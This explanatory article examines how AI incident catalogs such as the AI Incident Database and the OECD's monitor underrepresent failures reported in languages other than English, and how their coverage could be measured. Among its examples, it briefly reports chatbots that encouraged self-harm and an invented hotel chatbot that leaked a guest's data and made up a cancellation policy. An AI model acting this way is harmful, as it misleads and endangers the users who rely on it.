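# AI failures reported outside English and their absence from English-language incident catalogs

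## What incident catalogs are and how they are used to judge whether a failure is new

An AI incident catalog is a public collection of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Editors or software gather the events, mostly from news reports, and give each one a title, a date, a short summary and links to its sources. Typical entries include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and police arresting an innocent person after a false facial recognition match. The idea comes partly from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program gives each known software weakness a single reference number so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, name that program as an inspiration for their catalog, which they built to make repeats of known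 harms less likely.

Researchers, engineers and journalists also use catalogs to check whether a failure has happened before. This check depends on how complete the catalogs are, and the main ones draw heavily on news in English. They may not include a failure that a Korean or Japanese newspaper described years ago, so someone who finds no match and calls a failure the first of its kind may be wrong.

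### The main catalogs

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a small nonprofit. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to do with it. The database's *About* page names two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named person with 93. Much of the collection therefore depends on what one editor reads and looks for.

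*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what sources report and do not rule on whether it is true. Near harm covers cases such as a bank employee stepping in just before the victim of a voice-cloning scam sends the money. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone is recorded as an "issue" instead. The editors usually reject errors confined to testing and fabricated citations caught in a private draft.

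AIID counts reports and incidents separately, so several news articles about one crash are several reports but one incident. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which took the figures from a tracker at MIT. In late September the newest record on AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was Incident 1697. The number of incidents in the database should be somewhat lower than that, because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers. They assigned 148 new numbers between May and July, and at that pace the numbering would have reached roughly 1,800 by early December.

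The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Here software does the collecting: it monitors the news, and language models sort the events. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

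- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident but has not done so. AIM lists both incidents and hazards. On December 1, 2026, it added an entry about people who used AI tools and plain copy-and-paste to get past the masking on South Korean parole records, exposing the personal data of 507 people. That day it also added an entry about a warning from Denmark's central bank on AI and financial stability, where nothing had yet gone wrong.

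In early December 2026, the OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, which makes it by far the largest catalog, but this figure is a poor guide to how many separate failures it covers. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 full matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and entries about the problem in general, three individual cases remained.

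The third large catalog is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes it as a public database developed by independent researchers, with its own submission form. Its curators work by hand, like AIID's, but they cover a wider range of cases, including controversies and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes publicly known, amounts to a crisis, an emergency, a loss or a disruption, and causes or could cause harm. The interrupted bank transfer would probably count as an incident here, as it does in AIID, but under the OECD's wording it looks more like a hazard.

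The best recent figure for AIAAIC's size combines it with AIID. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three catalogs as they stood in early September 2026, after dropping the AIM records in which no harm had occurred. The merged set has 9,001 incidents, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC together and another 6,129 from AIM. AIID had issued fewer than 1,700 incident numbers by then, so more than 1,100 of the 2,872 must have been in AIAAIC but not in AIID. A search of AIID alone therefore misses many incidents that AIAAIC holds, even though both catalogs are edited by hand and work largely from public news.

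### Incidents and failure modes

An incident is a single event, while a failure mode is a kind of failure that can recur in many incidents.

Suppose that a hotel chain in Portugal trains a booking chatbot on old customer messages. A guest asks the chatbot what a reservation looks like, and it shows her an earlier guest's real name and phone number. It then tells her, falsely, that she can cancel free of charge, and she loses her deposit. This is one incident with two failure modes: the chatbot revealed personal data from its training text, and it made up a company rule. A year later, a bank's chatbot in Canada gives a customer someone else's home address from its training text, which is a new incident but not a new failure mode.

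Catalogs list incidents, but a claim of novelty is usually about a failure mode, since nobody doubts that the incident at the Canadian bank was a new event. A security researcher or reporter wants to say that no chatbot had revealed personal data in this way before, and the earlier incident in Portugal makes that claim false.

None of the three catalogs is organized to answer that kind of question. AIID labels some repeats as "variants", but only if they involve the same system as a known case and have similar causes and harms. The bank's chatbot is a different system, so it would not qualify. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the catalogs and lists causes as optional in AIID and the failure mechanism as not explicit in AIM or AIAAIC. The optional fields are often left empty. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that 188 of AIID's more than 750 incidents had labels from the Goals,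 Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covers technical causes. For the other three quarters, readers looking for a failure mode had to search the text, which might not contain the right words.

### From an empty search to a claim of novelty

Reviewers usually make only a brief check of whether a failure is new. When a journal referee or an engineer sorting bug reports, for example, sees a failure that looks unfamiliar, they search a catalog for the product's name and then for a few terms such as "chatbot" and "personal data". If they find no earlier case, the paper or press release describes the failure as the first of its kind.

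AIID's editors run a similar check, but only to find out whether a particular event already has a record. Atherton and McGregor recommend the database's incident list for this "duplicate and novelty checking". They say that before concluding a case is missing, an editor should also search the pages for the companies and people involved, their likely aliases and, where possible, a full copy of the database. An editor knows which names to search for, but a reviewer who wants to know whether *any* chatbot has failed in a certain way does not know the company, country or language of the earlier case.

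In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) call matching incidents by tool or vendor name the most obvious approach and the least reliable. A popular model appears in incidents from many unrelated uses, so most results are irrelevant, and the relevant incident may involve a different model. They instead have a language model write a short statement of each system's purpose, and then compare those statements. A search about one company's code-completion tool can then find a problem in another's. The method still cannot find incidents missing from the database, and they warn that "absence of a matching incident is not evidence of absence of risk".

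Searching a catalog takes minutes, and one earlier case is enough to show that a failure isn't new. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Its value as evidence of novelty depends on how likely the catalog was to include an earlier case if there was one.

Language affects that likelihood. Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to over-represent English-language reporting, along with wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and they caution that a lack of records does not show that a country has had no incidents. Mengesha and colleagues say much the same of news-based catalogs in general. An empty search is therefore less reliable when an earlier case may have been reported in another language. In the invented example, a Lisbon newspaper might have described the leak in detail, and Portugal's data protection authority might have published a decision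 on it. Both would be local-language records, meaning accounts in the language of the country where the failure happened. A researcher who then presented the Canadian case as the first would be making a false novelty claim, even though the evidence against it was available to anyone who could read Portuguese.

### Absent, partial or hard to find

An empty result can come about in three ways, and the reviewer sees the same blank page each time.

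The incident may be **absent**, meaning the catalog has no entry for it. An entry can be added later, so a statement that a case is missing needs a date. In November 2025, apparently AI-generated videos circulated in Kosovo, showing diaspora voters arriving at an airport in support of the politician Albin Kurti. AIID's record of the videos, Incident 1515, belongs to a batch that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes as added between May and July 2026, after a deliberate search back through local coverage. A search for that record in April 2026 would not have found it.

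The incident may have a **partial entry**, which records the event but leaves out one or more of its failure modes. The hotel might appear in a catalog under a title about a chatbot that invented a cancellation rule, with no mention of the leaked phone number. Even careful editors can produce partial entries, because Atherton and McGregor ask for descriptions of about 500 characters and tell editors not to list every allegation. This keeps records readable, but when an event went wrong in several ways, the entry may omit the failure that a later reviewer is looking for. Partial entries are also the most misleading kind, because a reviewer who reads the hotel's entry carefully may become more confident that no leak took place.

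An incident may also be in the catalog but hard to find because the search terms don't match the wording of the entry. A company may have one name in its own script and several spellings in English, and an editor may have written "disclosed customer details" where the reviewer typed "data leak". AIID's editors try to reduce this problem by treating translated names as aliases of a single entry. They also keep the full text of the articles they attach, so a detail missing from the English summary may still appear there in the original language. Incident 1691, on a knife attack in Zurich that the attacker reportedly planned with the help of ChatGPT, has an English title and an attached article in German, which adds that he bought beef to practise on. An English search for that detail could easily miss the article.

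Better search terms can recover an entry that is hard to find, and reading the attached articles may fill in a partial one. AIID makes both easier by offering its whole database for download, whereas Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM lets users export at most 100 results at a time. If an incident is absent from the catalog, the reviewer has to consult the local-language record.

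## How a local-language report reaches a catalog or is lost

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a catalog as a funnel with six filters, which an incident has to pass one after another. The invented hotel chatbot in Portugal, which showed a guest the name and phone number of an earlier guest, would meet them in this order:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone can notice it. The guest has to realise that the name on her screen belongs to a real person.
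2. Attribution: someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. If the hotel blames a clerk, nobody will connect the leak with the chatbot.
3. Recording: someone creates a record, and it survives. A Lisbon newspaper runs a story, or the data protection authority publishes a decision, and the page stays online.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it. For AIID, this means somebody who reads the Portuguese story, knows that the database exists and sends in a link.
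5. Capture: the catalog picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the catalog's definition of an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues count geography and language among several biases that act along this funnel, together with media interest and victims' ability to make themselves heard. They don't assign language to particular filters, but the hotel case suggests where it matters. Language is no obstacle when people in Portugal notice the leak, explain it and write it down in Portuguese. It seems to become one at the fourth filter, when the record has to reach someone who deals with a catalog, and at the fifth, when an editor or a piece of software has to process a Portuguese text.

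Language can also matter at the last filter. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a data leak belongs in AIID only if the AI system helped to cause it. If ordinary access controls failed, the leak is out of scope, even when the data belonged to a company's AI program. The Portuguese authority's decision would probably show which happened, but an editor with only a three-sentence English summary may be unable to tell, and may leave the case out.

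Other incidents drop out much earlier. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected has the money to bring a case, no journalist writes about it, and the system goes out of use before anyone has named the problem. Searching in more languages won't recover an incident like this, because there is no record to find. Such a search can recover only incidents that passed the first three filters and were stopped by a later one. For these, the useful measure is a catalog's **coverage**, the probability that it lists an incident of a given kind once someone has recorded the incident somewhere. Coverage depends only on the last three filters.

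### How the losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases "compound multiplicatively". An incident's chance of entering a catalog is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. They give no rates for the filters, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented pass rates | Chance of entering the catalog | Coverage |
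|---|---|---|
| 0.8 at all six filters | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 at reporting and at capture, 0.8 elsewhere | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 at reporting, 0.8 elsewhere | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Most incidents in the top row never reach the catalog, even though they pass each filter fairly often. In the middle row, language halves the pass rate at two filters, so the overall chance of being listed is a quarter of that in the top row. Of the incidents that somebody recorded, the catalog lists about one in eight in the middle row and about half in the top row.

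The bottom row allows for the possibility that the two language penalties may be one. If a Portuguese story reaches AIID's contributors only after a news agency has put it into English, every story that passes the reporting filter arrives at the capture filter in English and passes at the usual rate. Language then reduces a story's chance of being cataloged only once. The real catalogs probably fall between the two lower rows, since some reports arrive in their original language. Measuring the gap between English and other incidents would require actual rates, which the funnel does not supply.

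### AIID depends on what its contributors read

The AI Incident Database (AIID) started from a set of links that Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson had compiled. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, ran Google searches using keywords from those links. Yoon opened the results that looked relevant on the first three pages and kept those with good information about an event. Yoon excluded results that were purely hypothetical or academic and results about systems that had done no real harm. This first collection made up most of the database in its early years.

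The method favours incidents that many websites have written about, because those fill the first pages of results. It also favoured English. The AI Incident Database's *Database Roadmap* described the contents as "collected from and presented to the English reading world", and until August 2022 every report in the database was in English. An incident in Seoul could enter the database only if someone had written about it in English and the article ranked high enough for Yoon or a later contributor to see it.

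That month, McGregor and Varela announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (2022) that AIID would accept reports in 133 languages. The database now tags each report with its original language and machine-translates it into the site's display languages. These were English and Spanish at first, and by December they included French (McGregor, 2022, *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*). McGregor and Varela limited the number of display languages because they wanted people available to correct bad translations. They found the machine translations understandable but awkward, even between Spanish and English.

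This removed an obstacle at the capture filter, since a Korean article could now enter the database as it stood. It helped much less at the reporting filter, because someone still has to come across the Korean article, recognize that it describes an AI incident and submit it. Few people do this for AIID in any language. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, or 84 percent. An unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the other 934.

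Most contributors come across incidents in articles they happen to read and then submit them, according to AIID's correspondence with Mengesha and colleagues. The catalog's contents therefore depend on what a small group of people reads. Some contributors also set up keyword alerts or run searches, and some use Google Translate or a language model to cover sources in other languages. Translation tools let a contributor read a Korean article once they have found it, but finding it usually takes a search in Korean or a habit of checking Korean websites.

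One person can therefore change a country's coverage within weeks, as happened with Kosovo in 2026. Reports of AI-made and manipulated videos around an election there led Atherton to search the local press closely, then work back through older coverage for incidents that foreign outlets had mostly ignored. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what he chose to research.

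Before the Kosovo work, a similar search of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and southeastern Europe between February and April turned up several Croatian cases in which scammers had apparently used AI to alter videos of well-known people. One video of the footballer Luka Modrić dated from 2023, and three featuring other Croatians came from the second half of 2024. The cases entered the catalog between about 16 months and more than two years after they were first on record. Atherton concluded that much of the public record stays local when people who track incidents follow only the most visible stories in English.

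Some local documents now reach a catalog much faster. On November 9, 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, without injuring anyone. The city posted a notice on its website, and five days later the AI Incident Database (AIID) had filed an English translation of it under Incident 1825. Another report from the same day is a warning from the Medical Chamber of Slovenia about an altered video of a surgeon who appears to endorse a parasite remedy. In both cases, AIID filed a document that came directly from a local institution, with no English news story in between.

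In their guide, which they revised in October 2026, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to offset the database's tilt toward English by searching local outlets and regulators' pages and by using non-English search terms "when feasible". As the basis for a new record, they rank a clear primary document, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing, above a news article. The Portuguese authority's decision on the hotel would therefore be a better starting point than any English story about it. How often the advice leads to a new entry depends on how much time the editors have, which is hard to judge from outside.

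### AIM reads the news for about four days

AIM collects stories automatically, without relying on submissions, from Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. According to the OECD, AIM retrieves the clusters that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that look irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. Both models repeat these steps on the individual articles. If the articles' labels differ from the cluster's, the cluster gets the most common label among its articles.

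About 1,000 clusters go through this process each day. The OECD says in one place that this yields around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it yields 30. The higher figure looks closer to current practice, since AIM listed about 19,000 entries when an OECD page showed the additions for November 12, and about 500 more by the start of December.

AIM can miss a local story at the first step if the story's wording doesn't produce an AI tag. A newspaper that writes about the hotel's "virtual assistant" or "booking system" may never mention artificial intelligence, and the language models would then have nothing to classify. The regional paper that first ran the story also might not be among AIM's sources, which the OECD describes as reputable international news outlets. AIM collects only news for now, so it can't pick up a leak that appears only in a regulator's decision. The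 OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

If a cluster survives, another model, o3-mini, writes the entry's title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which the software selects by the outlet's rank in its own country. This gives a leading Korean newspaper a fair chance against a global one, but a fact reported only in articles that weren't selected, such as those from small outlets, will not reach the summary. AIM writes the summary when it adds the entry, so facts reported later will also be missing. If reporters learned about the hotel chatbot's false cancellation rule first and the leaked phone number ten days later, the entry would omit the leak.

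Finally, the software checks for duplicates. It uses a numerical measure of text similarity to find the ten summaries already in AIM that are closest to the new one. It then uses the model o3-mini to determine whether any of them describes the same event.

AIM runs every day on events that are one to four days old, and it adds articles to an entry for up to four days after the event. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events, despite the check for duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues think this affects AIM's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or even years later.

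Stories that reach English late are especially prone to this problem. Suppose a Korean newspaper reports a chatbot's data leak on March 1, and an international news agency first mentions it on March 22, when a regulator fines the company. If AIM collected the Korean article, the agency's story will probably start a second entry. If it didn't, its only entry will appear three weeks after the leak became public and may be mostly about the fine.

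An entry's date can mislead readers about which of two failures came first. OECD's entry on the South Korean parole records is dated December 1, 2026, although the files had exposed people's data for more than a year. AIID's dates are less likely to mislead, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, and the publication date only as a last resort.

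### Which languages AIM takes in

Before November 2024, AIM seems to have worked from English articles. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes the older method and reports that Event Registry processed more than 150,000 English articles a day. Software first identified the names of companies, products and people in each sentence. It then classified whether the sentence described an AI incident involving a particular pair of them, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system. The classifier was built on RoBERTa, a language model trained on English text. In testing, it had a recall of 90 percent, meaning it found nine out of ten sentences that described an incident. That is a good result, but it doesn't account for incidents that never appeared in the articles.

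Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped to build AIM, reported in a Slovenian-language paper, *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, that AIM held 12,883 incidents and hazards at the end of August 2024. When they filtered the list for Slovenia, two remained. Slovenia is small and may have had few incidents, so the low number alone proves little. But one of the two entries was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions, and the only link to Slovenia they found was a passing remark in an English-language article that the company used more electricity than the whole country.

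AIM's current language coverage is harder to establish. The current methodology page repeats the figure of 150,000 articles a day without the word "English", and it doesn't name any languages. The OECD may have added articles in other languages, or it may only have reworded the sentence. In late September 2026, the OECD's search form let users filter AIM by four languages: Arabic, English, French and German.

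If the form lists every language that the OECD's AIM takes in, then AIM does not take in Korean, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. Yet it has entries on quite local stories from places where people speak those languages. In May it listed a case of two high school students in Taichung, Taiwan, who had made sexual deepfakes of nearly 20 victims, and in November one about a hacker in the Spanish city of Ciudad Real. On December 1 it added fake photographs that had started a rumour about two South Korean actors, and a false picture of an ailing Egyptian actress, which could have come directly from the Arabic press.

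The Korean, Taiwanese and Spanish entries may be there because AIM takes in more languages than the form offers, or because it found English versions of these stories. The English summaries are consistent with both explanations, so a reviewer can check the language of the articles behind an entry. Until the OECD publishes a list of the languages AIM covers, it is safest to assume that AIM covers Arabic, English, French and German directly and that its coverage of other languages is uncertain.

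The recent entries suggest that the gap is narrowing for new events. The OECD is also reprocessing entries from before November 2024 with the current method, but as the OECD describes it, this means relabeling events that AIM had already collected. It would not add a Korean or Japanese story from 2021 that was missing from the English articles.

### What gets translated

A failure in a non-English-speaking country needed an English account to be listed in AIID before August 2022 and, apparently, in AIM before November 2024. Such accounts come mainly from international news agencies, which sell their stories to other outlets, and from the English editions of local newspapers and agencies. Their editors chose what to translate without incident catalogs in mind, but those choices determined much of what the catalogs could include.

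Incident 36 in AIID shows that this route worked for some cases. A camera system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a bus. McGregor and Varela used the case as an illustration in the same post that explained that all of AIID's reports had been in English. Chinese incidents could therefore enter the database if the story appealed to editors writing for readers abroad. The bus story was easy to explain and rather funny, so it was more likely to get an English version than a regulator's finding that a little-known company had mishandled chat logs.

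Translation also tends to shorten a story. A local newspaper may follow a case for weeks, while a news agency sends out a few hundred words on the part foreign readers will find most striking. If the system failed in two ways, the agency may leave out the less striking failure, and a catalog that relies on the English story will have a partial entry. (AIID's entry on the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda is also partial.) More articles don't necessarily help, because outlets often reprint an agency's text. The three articles AIM uses to write a summary may all contain the same account. Atherton and McGregor advise AIID's editors to avoid rewrites that add no original reporting, and to prefer a local source if it has facts that appear nowhere else.

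Even a good English version doesn't guarantee a prompt entry. On September 2, 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning software to cheat more than 20,000 victims. Focus Taiwan, the English service of the country's Central News Agency, published a story that day that gave the main suspects' surnames in Chinese characters and described how the group divided its work. AIID's copy of the story is dated November 14, more than ten weeks later.

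## How large the gap is and how it can be measured

The Taipei indictments reached AIID ten weeks late. Other local stories never reach it, and nobody has published a count of them. The available figures are mostly shares, such as the proportion of a catalog's incidents that come from one country. These shares vary widely between countries, but they are a poor guide to coverage because they also depend on how many incidents each country had and recorded.

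### Shares by country and language

In *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) calculated that African incidents averaged about 1.3 percent of AIM's total between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 4.2 percent of AIID's. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Most of the cataloged African incidents are deepfakes, scams and frauds, which are fairly easy to notice. These figures don't isolate the effect of language, though. Many newspapers in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa publish in English, and African incidents are still scarce in the catalogs.

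*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives an older count for AIAAIC, based on the country labels on its 905 incidents in May 2024. The United States alone had 424 incidents, or 47 percent. Britain had 59, China 53, India 21 and Canada 18. The paper lists only the seven most common labels (the other two include the word "Global"), and Canada is last. Japan and South Korea therefore can't have had more than 18 incidents each, leaving aside any that AIAAIC labeled with several countries. Nobody seems to have published exact counts for the two, but anyone could make them from the country column in AIAAIC's public spreadsheet.

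AIID had no country field at the time, so Agarwal and Nene looked at where its reports came from. The eight most common sources were *The Guardian*, *The Verge*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Wired*, *Vice*, Reuters and the BBC, all of which publish in English. The organizations that most often deployed the AI systems involved were American: Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise.

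Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed a March 2025 copy of AIID with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They described the reports as coming "almost exclusively" from English-language media. They mention this as a limitation and give no count, but anyone could make one from AIID's language tags. AIID had accepted reports in other languages for two and a half years by March 2025, so the policy seems to have changed little.

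Even an exact count would measure the language of the reports, not where the incidents happened. AIID's Incident 610, for example, is about fake nude images of girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. It would still be a Spanish incident in the catalog if every article attached to it were in English.

### Why a low share does not prove low coverage

Suppose that newspapers and regulators in one country record 1,000 AI incidents, and a catalog lists 100 of them. In a second country they record 50, and the catalog lists 10. The second country accounts for only 9 percent of the catalog's 110 incidents, but the catalog covers 20 percent of that country's recorded incidents, compared with 10 percent of the first country's.

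Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw incident count combines: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how widely AI systems are used, and how often a system causes harm per use. A country where few companies use AI will have few failures to report, while one where journalists can't safely criticize the government may have many failures but few records of them. Either country would have a low share of the entries even in a catalog that listed every recorded incident in the world.

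High shares can mislead as well, as Kosovo's did in AIID after an editor had searched its press closely.

Some differences are nevertheless hard to explain without a gap in coverage. AIAAIC listed similar numbers of incidents for Britain and China in 2024, although China has about twenty times as many people. If it covered both countries equally well, Britain must have had more than twenty times as many reported AI incidents per head. Censorship could explain part of this by keeping some failures out of the Chinese press. But a factor of twenty seems too big for censorship alone, given how widely Chinese companies and public bodies use AI.

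Researchers who study natural disasters can test such suspicions against outside records. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compares German news about landslides with EM-DAT and WB-GLHM. Countries in the Global North accounted for 46 percent of the landslide events in German news, but only 14 percent in EM-DAT and 24 percent in WB-GLHM. German newspapers overreported landslides in southern and western Europe and underreported those in Southeast Asia. The size of the bias depends on which outside source a researcher trusts, but both show that German news overrepresented the Global North.

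AI incidents have no equivalent of EM-DAT, the international disaster database. A chatbot's data leak usually leaves no trace that an outsider could find later, unlike a landslide, which geologists can find even if no newspaper mentioned it. The best available substitute is a local-language record compiled without using the English-language catalog.

### Whether the catalogs are at fault

Iradukunda argues that the shortage of African incidents is structural and "not a failure of the databases". Catalogs depend on public reports, and few organizations in Africa monitor AI harms, so many harms never become public. AIID already scans African news and fact-checking services. The argument is not an independent assessment, because it appeared on AIID's own blog and Iradukunda thanks Atherton and McGregor there for their comments.

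There is good evidence that many harms never become public, even in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with American users in 2025. They found 12 matching entries in AIID for that year, six of them about individual people. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but even if it is much too high, nearly all of these conversations are missing from the public record.

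News editors also filter out some incidents. Eisensee and Strömberg found in 2007 that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media, according to *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025). A catalog that relies on American media will have the same bias, but one that also uses the local press can avoid much of it.

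Other evidence points to the catalogs' methods. AIID was English-only for about 30 of the 78 months that Iradukunda studied, and McGregor and Varela announced the end of that period in August 2022. The Croatian deepfakes that AIID added in 2026 had been public for more than a year before an editor looked for them. AIID's share of African incidents is about three times AIM's, but the shares should be similar if the only problem were that African harms stay private. AIM's many duplicates may account for some of the difference, because a heavily reported American event can fill several entries, but duplication also results from AIM's method.

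Iradukunda's explanation works well for harms that nobody recorded, but less well for those that appear in a local newspaper or a regulator's decision and are still missing from the catalogs. AIID's small budget is a fair excuse for many of these omissions, but more searching would reduce them. To find out how many there are, someone would have to start from the local records and check whether each harm is in a catalog.

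### Sampling a local-language record

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a catalog's coverage by language. A researcher could do this fairly simply by drawing cases at random from a local-language record, such as all the decisions of Portugal's data protection authority that involve AI. After discarding any cases that fall outside the catalog's definition of an incident, the researcher would look up the rest in a dated copy of the catalog, trying every likely spelling of the names. The proportion found would be an estimate of coverage.

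Suppose the sample has 50 cases and the catalog lists 10 of them. The estimated coverage is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 percent. The interval is needed because a different 50 cases from the same record would have given a somewhat different result. A sample of 200 cases with 40 matches would narrow the interval to about 15 to 26 percent.

The researcher should also read the entries. If four of the ten don't mention the failure mode being studied, such as the leak of personal data, someone searching for that failure would find only six of the 50 cases, or 12 percent.

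This result would still not measure a gap between languages, because catalogs miss English-language cases too. The researcher needs a second sample from a comparable English record, such as the decisions of Britain's data protection regulator. If the catalog lists 20 of 50 British cases, its coverage of them is 40 percent, and the gap between the two countries is 20 percentage points. The interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 36 points, so samples of this size are barely large enough to show that a gap exists. The samples should also match in period and type of failure. A fatal car crash is much more likely to enter a catalog than a dispute about chat logs, whatever the language.

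The measured gap also depends on which records a study checks the catalog against. AIID's editors now look for regulators' notices when they can, so a sample of regulators' decisions could make the catalog seem more complete than a sample from regional newspapers would. A careful study would use both kinds of source.

### Estimating the total from two lists

A sample from one record shows roughly how much of that record a catalog covers. Statisticians use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the total number of incidents, including those on no available list. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. Epidemiologists apply it to incomplete lists of patients. Mengesha and colleagues, who want AI monitoring to borrow from epidemiology, cite a 1993 paper on the method.

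With incidents, two lists take the place of the two catches. If the first list has n1 incidents, the second has n2, and m incidents appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the lists have 200 and 150 incidents and share 60. The first list then contains 40 percent of the second. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should contain about 40 percent of them. Since it has 200, the total is about 500. The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are on neither. Chance alone would give this estimate a margin of error of about 80 in each direction.

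The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two catalogs that draw on the same English news don't meet this condition. Suppose there really are 500 recorded incidents, of which 250 appeared in English-language media and 250 only in other languages. Two catalogs, again with 200 and 150 incidents, both rely on the English stories. Because they pick from the same 250 incidents, they will share about 120 of them, where independent lists would share 60. The formula now gives:

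200 × 150 / 120 = 250

The formula's estimate of 250 is the number of incidents that appeared in English. The other 250 could not enter either catalog, so they don't affect the overlap. Together, the two catalogs contain 230 different incidents, which is 92 percent of the estimate but only 46 percent of the actual total of 500.

The real catalogs have this problem to some degree. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably draw on "substantially overlapping" sources. AIID and AIAAIC are not independent either, because AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene. Copying directly raises the overlap, and in the first example, 20 extra shared incidents would cut the estimate from 500 to 375.

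Some of AIM's sources are not in English. Allmendinger and colleagues describe an AIM record from November 2021 whose articles, on Meta's collection of data about minors, are in Greek. Greek isn't among the four languages in AIM's search form, so the form evidently doesn't list every language AIM takes in. But a few Greek articles don't make AIM independent of English news, and a total calculated from AIM and AIID would probably still be too low.

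Matching errors can have the opposite effect. If a researcher fails to notice that two entries describe the same event, m is too small and the estimated total is too large. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three catalogs, they first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number, then looked for further matches mainly among records dated within 45 days of each other. A language model sorted the records, with instructions to keep them separate in doubtful cases. This rule is sensible for a list of incidents, because a wrong merger deletes one, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate. Dates make matching especially difficult. Where both were known, the date in the catalog was a median of 117 days after the harm began.

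A better second list would come from people who work in the local language and don't consult the catalog. A researcher studying South Korea, for example, could compare an English-based catalog with a list drawn from Korean court judgments. Even these lists might overlap too much, because foreign reporters are more likely to notice a case once it reaches court. With a third list, statisticians can partly test and correct for this kind of link between lists.

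### Merged registers

Combining several catalogs does not necessarily broaden their coverage. In the example, combining the two English-based catalogs would produce a register of 350 records describing 230 incidents, but none of the 250 incidents reported only in other languages.

The register ai-incidents.eu, run by a company in Düsseldorf, opened with 25,824 records from seven international collections, according to the Austrian newspaper Heute. The collections include AIM, AIID, the security database MITRE ATLAS, and others on misbehaving AI models and on AI hallucinations in court cases. Heute cautions that several records can describe the same event. AIM alone lists about 19,500 incidents and hazards, which would be about three-quarters of the register's records if it included them all.

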